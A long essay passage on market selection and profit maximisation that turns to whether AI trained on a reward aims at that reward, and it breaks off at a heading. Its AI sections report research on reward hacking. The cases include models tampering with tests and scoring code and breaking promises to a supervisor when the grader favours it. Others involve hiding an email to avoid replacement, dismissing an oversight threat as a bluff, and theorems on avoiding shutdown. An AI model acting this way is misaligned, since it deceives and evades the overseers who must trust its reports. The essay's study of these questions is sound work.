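In 1964 Sidney Winter tried to find the conditions under which selection would produce an industry of profit maximisers. In the models he and Richard Nelson developed, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, all have access to the same technology, and face fixed prices. Under these assumptions, one way of running a firm is always the best, and the firms that follow it grow fastest and come to dominate the market. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, describes the saying that a firm must maximise profit to survive as an informal summary of a class of theorems.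 Because these theorems need such strong assumptions, Winter treats them as grounds for criticising standard theory.

Even where the assumptions hold, selection may be slow. If profit maximisers grow by 8 per cent a year and an equally large group of less ambitious firms grows by 5 per cent, the maximisers will own 64 per cent of the capital after 20 years and 94 per cent after a century. Luck can also interfere with selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model in which a firm's luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come to reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

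### Firms that pay out too much

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, the firms that maximise expected profit are the least likely to survive.

Profit here means the total that a firm can expect to pay out to its owners, with later payments counting for less. A firm's earnings vary randomly around an average, and no way of running the firm removes this risk. Extra capital adds less to a firm's earnings than the same money would earn in interest elsewhere. A firm closes permanently if its capital runs out.

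Under these assumptions, the owners do best if the firm builds up its capital to a certain level and then pays out everything above it. Holding more would make the firm safer, but would keep that money from the owners. Because the firm's capital never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses is certain to use it up eventually, and the expected time until the firm fails is finite.

A more cautious firm can do better. If it pays its owners a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings, then

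probability of surviving for ever = 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

where *m* is its average yearly earnings, *w* the yearly payment, *y* its starting capital and *s* the variance of a year's earnings.

Suppose a firm earns £10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. In the model, the firm maximises profit by paying out everything above a reserve of about £84,000. Starting with a full reserve, it lasts about 120 years on average, and its future payments are worth £200,000 today. If it pays a steady £8,000 a year instead, it has a 57 per cent chance of lasting for ever, but the payments are worth only about £134,000.

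The cautious firm can still attract investors. If money invested elsewhere brings in payments worth £1.50 for every pound, £84,000 has to bring in only £126,000, and the cautious firm can manage that. Dutta and Radner show that firms productive enough to beat the market's going rate can attract money without maximising anything. Even if new profit maximisers keep arriving, after a long time almost none of the surviving firms will be profit maximisers.

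This refutes the idea that survivors must be maximisers, though it may have little bearing on any particular decade. The average maximiser in the example lasts for over a century, and few real firms face unchanged conditions for that long. Takeovers could also change the outcome, because the cautious firm's growing reserve makes it more tempting to buy the firm and pay the money out. Dutta and Radner leave open how much takeovers would alter their results.

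### When prices move

Winter and Nelson's model held prices fixed, but when one kind of firm spreads, it usually changes the prices it faces. The economist Tjalling Koopmans suspected in 1957 that this would be a problem for Friedman's argument. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out what happens when prices respond to the growth of firms.

Blume and Easley found that selection does favour profit maximisers. If firms can grow only out of their own earnings and the economy reaches a steady state, only profit maximisers will be left in it. But the economy may never reach a steady state. A firm's profitability depends on prices, which depend on how much capital the other firms have, so a change in one firm keeps causing changes in the rest. They add that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

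Imagine a county with 30 bakeries that burn gas and 60 that burn wood. With so many burning wood, wood is dear and gas is cheap. The gas bakeries earn enough to double in number, and half of the wood bakeries close. Now 60 bakeries burn gas and 30 burn wood, so gas is the dear fuel, and the next year the numbers switch back. Every baker may be earning as much as their oven allows. Yet if the fuels are otherwise equally good, a textbook would predict a steady 45 of each, and the county never gets there. (The side-blotched lizards go round in a similar way.)

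An economist who correctly assumed that every firm maximises profit could still be wrong about the economy. The long-run path in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* is not even Pareto optimal, so some rearrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

Even if firms can borrow or sell shares, Friedman's claim may not hold. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome, and investors judge every firm's prospects correctly, firms that fail to maximise will never find backers and the claim is trivially true. If some investors misjudge those prospects, the outcome depends on whether they lose their money.

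### A favourable bet

Suppose a bet doubles your stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. You start with £100 and can bet repeatedly. If you stake everything each time, your expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 a round, which is the highest possible. After ten rounds the expected amount is £619. But you will have money left only if you win every round, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The expected amount is high because in that case you would have £102,400.

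If you stake a fifth of your money each time, a win multiplies your wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Over many rounds you will win about 60 per cent of the time, so your wealth grows by a typical factor of

1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02

or 2 per cent a round. No other fixed fraction does better in the long run. Economists call this policy the Kelly rule.

| Share staked each round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
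|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | £724 | £450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | £5,050 | £749 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | £1.4 million | £3 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | £8.3 billion | £0 |

Someone who stakes half their money each round has a higher expected wealth than someone who stakes a fifth. But after 100 rounds, most of the people who still had money would be those who had staked less. Anyone who infers maximising from survival has to say which of these quantities the survivors maximised.

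In a financial market the odds depend on how everyone else bets. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and, in each round, divide all their money between a ticket that pays out on heads and one that pays out on tails. The coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One investor knows this and spends 60 per cent of her money on heads. The other thinks the coin is fair and spends half of his on heads. Each head multiplies her wealth relative to his by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the same factors as for staking a fifth, so after 100 typical rounds she owns 88 per cent of all the money, and the market's odds are close to the true ones. She would do just as well if she had chosen the same split without knowing anything about the coin.

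Blume and Easley report general results of this kind. When markets are complete, and traders are equally patient and each maximise expected utility by their own beliefs, then if any traders have correct beliefs, only they survive, whatever their appetite for risk. This can fail when markets are incomplete. Traders who are too optimistic may push the price of an asset so high that well-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and so gradually lose their share of the wealth.

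### Traders who choose at random

Economists have also asked how much order a market would have if nobody in it tried to maximise anything. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that even shoppers who choose at random will, on average, buy less of something when its price goes up. Suppose each shopper has £12 to spend on coffee and bread, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely. The average shopper spends £6 on coffee, which buys six cups at £1 each but only three at £2. The demand curve slopes downwards because the same budget buys less coffee at the higher price, without any shopper comparing options.

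Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, notes that Becker assumed an idealised auction and did not look at the rules of real markets. Sunder learned how much those rules can do while teaching a course on program trading in the late 1980s. The students had written trading programs and wanted their teacher to enter one too, so Sunder and Dan Gode wrote a program with a single line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between the item's cost and $200, and buyers offered a random price between zero and the item's value to them. The market did so well that Gode and Sunder spent months looking for bugs.

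Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared people with programs that traded at random. In their design, which Ladley (2012) describes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Traders could call out prices at any time, and a deal followed whenever a bid met an offer. Gode and Sunder tried five patterns of supply and demand with business students, random programs that could not trade at a loss, and random programs that could. They measured efficiency as traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. The students and the programs that could not trade at a loss both reached about 99 per cent. The programs without that limit reached 90 per cent or less, and their prices did not settle.

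Why do random traders do so well? If they can keep trying, a buyer and a seller who could both gain will sooner or later hit on a price that suits them. The main danger is that the wrong people trade. Suppose a seller has one item that cost nothing, one buyer values it at £1, and a large crowd of others value it at some smaller amount, *β*. If the seller picked somebody at random, the item would almost certainly go to the crowd, and the gain would be only *β*. If the highest bid wins, someone in the crowd will bid nearly *β*, and the first buyer's random bid will beat that with probability 1 − *β*. So

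expected efficiency = (1 − *β*) × 1 + *β* × *β* = 1 − *β* + *β*²

This is lowest at *β* = ½, where it is 75 per cent. The crowd seldom wins an item it values very little, and little is lost if it wins an item it values highly. Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81 per cent. So in this simple model the rules alone secure most of the possible gain, though they don't guarantee 99 per cent.

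Later work has weakened some of Gode and Sunder's other claims, including that prices converged. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, found that in a typical trading period the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. With random traders, the range of prices narrows towards the end of a period, but only because the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and leave. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, removed this effect by immediately giving another trader the same opportunity to trade whenever one was used up. Prices then still converged with people but not with random traders. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply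 and demand are lopsided.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the ban on losses a "budget constraint". Whoever runs a market can stop people from spending money they don't have, but can't know what an item is worth to a buyer and has no reason to stop her from overpaying. The trader herself has to refuse a bad deal. Gjerstad and Shachat are right about this, so the experiment shows that markets work with very little concern for profit, not with none at all. A random trader turns down losses but never changes its bid to earn more.

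However, that result depends on the traders' repeated fresh draws. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes them, and avoiding losses is then no longer enough to make the market efficient, but learning helps a great deal.

None of this makes the market directed at the total gain. Suppose two buyers value an item at £10 and £8, and two sellers can make one each, for £2 and £4. Both items will sell, for a total gain of £12. If making each item also does £5 of smoke damage to a neighbour who isn't in the market, the total gain falls to £2. It would be £3 if only the £10 buyer and the £2 seller traded. The traders will still sell both items, whether they are random programs or shrewd business students acting in their own interest.

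### Firms that do want profit

Real firms don't choose their prices at random. They hire accountants, drop products that lose money and pay managers bonuses for higher earnings. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used machine learning to find strategies that earn more than simple random ones, so a trader who cares about money has a reason to stop behaving like Gode and Sunder's programs.

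Alchian would not have disagreed. He wrote that his paper did not deny that people in business pursue goals, and he expected firms to imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error. He argued that an economist can often predict how an industry will behave without knowing how far its firms do these things. A bakery can aim at profit while the market also drives unprofitable bakeries out of business.

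You can find out how much adaptation and selection each contribute by following individual firms. Suppose the average cost of making a loaf in a town falls from £1.70 to £1.60. The fall is due to adaptation if the same bakeries are open and each has cut its costs, and to selection if the higher-cost bakeries have closed and the survivors' costs haven't changed. In most towns it will be due to both.

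Every firm in an industry can aim at profit without the industry as a whole doing so. Suppose a loaf costs £1 to make, including the baker's own wage, and a town buys 300 − 100*p* loaves a day at a price of *p* pounds. If the bakers all agreed to charge £2, they would sell 100 loaves and share a profit of £100. But each of them could win the others' customers by charging a little less, and if they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to £1. They then sell 200 loaves and make no profit. Some buyers would have paid nearly £3 a loaf, and together the buyers are £200 better off than if there were no bread, compared with £50 when the price was £2. The total gain to buyers and bakers rises from £150 to £200, the largest possible, although each baker was trying to increase their own profit.

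## Does an AI trained to raise a score aim at the score?

Unlike the bakers, who never aimed at the total gain, AI companies build a training process in order to raise a particular score, and it usually works. It is then tempting to say that the AI they end up with wants a high score, but this runs together three claims:

- Training tends to raise the score.
- The trained system scores high.
- The trained system is directed at the score, so it would change what it does if it needed a different course to earn points.

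The first two claims are often true and easy to check. The third doesn't follow from them, though it may still be true of some systems. Most of the evidence about language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

### One step of training

Imagine a robot at a fork in a path. It turns right with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*θ*)

where *θ* is a number stored in the robot. At *θ* = 0 it turns right half the time. A right turn earns 1 point and a left turn earns nothing. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, each try changes *θ* by

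step size × reward × slope

The slope gives the direction that makes the latest choice more likely. It is 1 − *p* after a right turn and −*p* after a left turn. With a step size of 1, the first right turn raises *θ* from 0 to 0.5, which raises *p* to 62 per cent. A second right turn raises *p* to 71 per cent. Left turns leave *θ* unchanged because their reward is zero.

A language model has billions of such numbers, called parameters, and each training step changes all of them slightly in the direction that should raise the reward. When a model learns to predict text, the steps lower an error instead. Either way, training tends to improve the score but doesn't guarantee a high one. A chess program might go from losing every game to losing nine in ten and then stop improving, as the council did when it adjusted its traffic lights a few seconds at a time.

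The reward appears in the rule that changes *θ* but not in the rule that steers the robot. Suppose training stops when *θ* reaches 5, so that the robot turns right more than 99 per cent of the time. If you then move the points to the left-hand path, the robot will keep turning right unless you train it further. It was never directed at the score, even though it scored almost perfectly before the points moved.

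### Running past the coin

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguished a system that has been optimised for something from a system that optimises for it. Training searches through possible parameters, so they call it the base optimiser. An image classifier makes few errors because training searched for parameters that produce few errors, but the classifier itself doesn't search when it labels a photograph. Training may sometimes produce a network that does search, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective could differ from the one used in training, and they use the term "inner alignment" for making the two match.

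An experiment with the video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), soon illustrated this. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

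They distinguished this from a failure of capability, which covered agents that died or got stuck. An agent that missed the coin and reached the end had kept its skill, but used it to get somewhere the designers had never meant to reward.

Three imaginary agents illustrate what we can and can't learn by moving the coin. A further test might include a sign saying that a red flag now earns the points.

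| Agent | Coin at the right end | Coin moved to the middle | Sign says the flag scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the right | Gets the points | Runs past the coin | Ignores the flag |
| Goes for coins | Gets the points | Gets the points | Takes the coin and earns nothing |
| Goes for points | Gets the points | Gets the points | Takes the flag and gets the points |

Training with the coin at the right end rewards all three agents equally, so the training scores don't favour the one that goes for points.

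An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it whenever the coin lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference might only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

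More varied training stopped agents from running past the coin. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to collect it wherever it was. But reliably going for coins is not the same as aiming at points, and only something like the flag would test whether an agent aims at points.

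### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, made the general argument in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, just as each right turn raised *θ*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He thought many people had misunderstood the role of reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, and these people had concluded that very capable agents would be reward optimisers.

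Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. On this account, the rewards strengthen the robot's habit of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the rewards, it still has no reason to want to press it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

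One objection is that training selects for agents with high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the room, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for fitness but produced people who buy diet cola, a drink with almost no calories.

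Mathematical guarantees don't show that a trained AI aims at its score either. Some learning methods provably reach the policy that earns the most reward, but only if they can take account of every possible state. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of states and passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If you learned this way and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to where you are now, and you would travel to take it. Real agents don't learn like this, and a robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

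Critics object that Turner's essay covers too few kinds of system. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the essayist Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This is clearly right for a program that contains a model of the reward and searches for actions that score highly under the model. Changing that model changes the program's choices. Turner limited the essay to methods without such planning, and accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward.

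Turner's argument works well against the conclusion that an AI trained with reward will aim at reward, but it gives less support to the conclusion that it won't. If picking up rubbish always earns reward, training favours neither a robot that likes tidiness nor one that likes reward. Turner concedes that varied training may even favour aiming at reward, because an agent rewarded for both solving mazes and writing sonnets could find that reward is the only thing the two tasks share.

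Turner has also withdrawn the 2022 essay's argument that an agent can't begin by thinking about reward because it doesn't yet know what reward is. A language model has read a great deal about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect it by default.

### Models that cheat on tests

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began to report clear cases of models cheating on its software tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up to get impossibly high scores. The models could say that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked.

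METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR was estimating how long a task the model could handle, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

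These cases show systems getting high scores in ways nobody intended, but Turner argues that they don't show systems pursuing reward for its own sake. A program that writes out the expected answers to a test has found an unintended way of passing it. A reward optimiser would target the reward signal itself, for instance by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. When researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model towards this, it altered the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

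A better clue is whether training a model to earn reward makes it cheat more often on other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models with the earlier versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent on coding tasks, which featured heavily in the training, and 43 per cent on the rest.

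Most of their eight settings record only whether a model took a shortcut, but two compare its behaviour when the stakes differ. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test measures how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for happy ones. In the other, a model decides which emails its user should read. One email recommends replacing either the user's email assistant or the user's assistant for Slack, a chat program, and the test checks whether the model hides the email more often when it recommends replacing the email assistant. Such comparisons come closer to testing what a system aims at, but they aren't conclusive, since a model might omit the link to avoid irritating an angry customer, or hide the email to avoid being replaced.

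Greater ability may also explain some of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. Tests of whether language models pursue goals face the same difficulty, because a model can fail either because it doesn't try or because it isn't able to succeed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures whether models use the abilities they have. For example, a model that can measure a block accurately when that is the whole task, but measures carelessly when asked to build the tallest tower, is less than fully directed at building a tall tower. By this standard most of the models tested fell short, including those from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

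*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's surroundings without making the task harder, and the agent still performed well. But harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals could disrupt its performance. The paper also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. Both studies concern goals that a person gave the model, so they help show whether language models can aim at something, but they don't settle whether the models aim at their training score.

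### Habits that spread

Models that learn to cheat in one setting can go on to cheat in another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a toy environment where they could pass the visible tests without solving the problem, then gave them HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Up to 41 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Either a general aim of passing tests or a collection of tricks that work in more than one setting would explain this.

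A third possibility is that learning to cheat corrupts a model's goals more broadly, as Anthropic reported in 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated that work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat in most conditions, but the effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials on a test called "Frame Colleague", but in 4 per cent on a test of whether it would interfere with a monitor. In one condition the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

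Training can also produce a rewarded behaviour that the model explains in terms of something else. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open model gpt-oss-20b written rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for breaking them. One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The original model went from answering 8 per cent of these requests to 82 per cent in 60 training steps, and the models that had learned the rules caught up after 120 steps.

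In 92 per cent of the harmful answers from the rule-trained models, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The same was true of only 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers. The reward shaped what the models did, but the reasons they gave were about weapons and rules, not the score. In a second experiment, on programming, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of tasks, and the rule-trained models learned to cheat too.

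Training on scores doesn't always lead to cheating, though. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times each on twenty tasks. More of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks, and two tasks produced no cheating. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

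In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the one with the flag. They asked whether a model would behave differently if it believed that its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, rewarded something else.

The researchers couldn't simply tell the model what the grader liked, because it might suspect a test. Instead, they trained it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described the grader's preferences. Early attempts failed because models assumed that all the authorities wanted the same thing. So the researchers made two copies of each model. They trained one on documents saying that the grader liked one style of code and users liked the opposite style, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped.

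Let *r*₁ be how often the model uses a style when the grader is supposed to like it, and *r*₂ how often it does so when users like it and the grader doesn't. The measure is

gap = ln[*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)] − ln[*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a model that ignores both gets zero. The measure mostly worked on models the team deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four tests.

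They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training meant only to improve ability, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the gap changed comparatively little.

The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse.

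| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot kept or broke its word depending on which it predicted would score higher. By the test of changed circumstances, it was largely directed at the grader's approval, and training had made it more so. This is the best evidence so far that a trained system aims at its score.

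Training that led models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit its own tests. On short programming tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Both sets of documents also made the early snapshot more honest than it had been without them, but this shared side effect can't explain why the difference between the two copies grew so much.

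### Thinking about the score

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) read the reasoning of the same o3 snapshots. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training. The model also speculated more about hidden tests and what they would reward. Yet successful cheating in the training environments stayed very rare over the same period, so a model can evidently think about the score without exploiting the grader.

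*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the model was told to produce one kind of number but given a hint that the grader would reward another. The late snapshot followed the hint more often than the early one. It sometimes did so even when told that people would then read its reasoning, because it concluded that the threat was a bluff. The finished o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less. In another test, in which the model could falsify a log, safety training cut reasoning about oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples and bad behaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or stopped writing that reasoning down.

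Researchers at Anthropic have looked for thoughts of this kind with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 2026). Because the tool can produce false statements, they checked its output by a second method. In an earlier version of the model, signs that it was thinking about a grader became more common during training, mainly in coding exercises whose graders were easy to exploit. Most of these signs indicated only that the model believed it would be graded.

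When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model's reward fell, and it spent less effort flagging small decisions as judgement calls and announcing that it had followed instructions. So thinking about a grader did affect the model's behaviour, but mainly how it presented its work. There was also much less of this activity in transcripts from ordinary use inside the company.

None of this meets Turner's standard for being proved wrong. The standard requires a system that, after ordinary training, chooses to get the reward without doing the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied situations, and also interferes with the reward signal itself. Turner is entitled to a strict definition, but it leaves out what a model predicts the grader will favour, which matters to anyone relying on these models. A supervisor who receives a promise from the late o3 snapshot needs to know this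 whether or not the model would ever tamper with the stored reward value.

### What "tend to seek power" counts

Turner also worked on a set of theorems in which "tend" has a different meaning. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the word refers to how many reward functions make it best to keep options open. The paper is easy to misread as a prediction that AI systems will grab more power as they run or as developers train them.

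Suppose a robot can go through a door on the left and be switched off for good, or through a door on the right and then settle in either the kitchen or the garden. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, which gives six possible reward functions. Being switched off is worth the most in two of them, and in the other four the robot does best by going right. So for most of these reward functions, the best policy avoids being switched off. The set of all six is called the orbit of any one of them.

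In these papers, power roughly means how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1/2 behind the left door and 2/3 behind the right, where it can pick the better of two rooms. With nine rooms on the right, it can expect 9/10 there, and going right is best for nine-tenths of the orders.

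The 2019 paper proved that, under certain conditions, keeping more options open is best for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to three-quarters for one of the original examples. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once Pac-Man's best choice, because death leaves one outcome and survival leaves many. It also extends the argument from optimal policies to any decision-maker that can easily be retargeted by changing its parameters.

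Counting reward functions does not show which one a real system has. An engineer who wants the robot to switch itself off at six o'clock will choose one of the two orders that favour the left door, and the theorem will still be true. The theorems also do not show that training produces a system that ranks outcomes and picks the best. The robot at the fork, which has a single number *θ*, does neither. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Turner said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about producing the AI we want.

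The theorems support a forecast only if we also assume that a system plans by comparing outcomes, that staying switched on really does keep more of those outcomes within its reach, and that its training didn't pick out the unusual goals that favour being switched off. The third assumption is the hardest to judge. A model that cares only about its grade on the current task has little use for staying on after it has been graded, though it might well want access to the grader before then. A model that wants good grades so that nobody will retrain it has more reason to stay on afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't reliably tell these two motives apart in o3.

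## What goes wrong when an observed tendency is adopted as a goal?

An engineer choosing a goal for a machine might look for a quantity that already tends to rise on its own. Some defend this choice by arguing that nature or history tends to raise the quantity, so we or our machines ought to raise it too. Others say only that the quantity has risen along with good things in the past, and expect a machine that maximises it to bring more of them. The first is a moral argument, while the second is about design and can go wrong even when nobody has confused facts with values.

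### The purpose of a tornado

In *Into the Cool* (2005), Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan explain in physical terms why life exists. Their slogan is "nature abhors a gradient", where a gradient is a difference across a distance, such as in pressure or temperature. A tornado forms between masses of high and low pressure and evens them out. "The tornado's function, its purpose, is to eliminate the gradient," they write, and they give life "a similar natural purpose". In their account, life reduces the gradient between the hot sun and cold space, and has grown more complex over billions of years while doing so.

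Their next book on the subject was *The Purpose of Life* (2011). According to the synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website, life may have other purposes as well. The environmental biochemist Arne Jernelov was less guarded when he wrote about their lectures in the *Taipei Times* (2004). If you turn a full bottle upside down, it empties in glugs, but if you spin it first, an eddy forms and the water runs out faster. Jernelov explained that living things similarly speed up the breakdown of energy gradients, so life at last has "a higher meaning in the eyes of science".

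The eddy does empty the bottle faster, but that is only an effect. By Wright's test, a thing's function has to help explain why the thing is there. A tornado is there because of a pressure difference and dies down as the difference disappears, so eliminating the difference doesn't explain why the tornado exists. Organisms do pass Wright's test for some of their effects, such as catching light or food. In his review of *Into the Cool*, the physicist Christopher Jarzynski (2006) agreed that life has to keep degrading energy to survive, but doubted that a need to do this as efficiently as possible drives evolution. He also pointed out that not every gradient tends to disappear, since a drop of oil in water stays together.

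Even if the physics were right, it would not help a woman choose between nursing and law, because she will degrade energy in either job. If degrading more were better, she should spend her savings on petrol and burn it. We can draw advice from the physics only if we add the premise that what nature tends to do is good. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The premise needed here is false. For most of history a large share of children died before they grew up, and few people think doctors were wrong to reduce that share.

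Someone can believe in natural purposes without adopting them as goals. In *Purposive physics* (2024), Chris Jeynes and Michael Parker argue that physics can define an "entropic purpose" for a system and that this purpose is built into the universe. But they add that human purposes have no such pared-down definition. Even if their measure is useful in physics, it doesn't give anyone a reason to act.

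### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, adopts an observed tendency as a goal. Its supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. They take it to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as forms of the same process. E/acc therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". An e/acc manifesto that Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising* calls the universe "an optimization process".

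A reader replied under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer, but who says the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor may describe the nitrogen cycle accurately, but that is no reason to withhold treatment.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique of e/acc on LessWrong, adds that if we have a choice in the matter, nature's preference can't be very strong. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. In an interview for the podcast *Manifold*, Verdon said that nobody has the power to stop progress. That is compatible with founding a movement to speed it up, although the combination seems odd. A river will reach the sea without help, and you can still dig a channel so that it gets there sooner. But you would need a reason to want it there sooner,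 other than the direction in which it already flows.

The *Notes* also cite Fisher's theorem to argue that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, so a society should protect variety and avoid central control. There may be good reasons to do both, but the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness due to selection. Average fitness can still fall, as it did among the cooperators and defectors. Similarly, if fishing firms differ in how fast they can empty a lake, competition will favour the fastest until no fish are left.

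### What dissipative adaptation predicts

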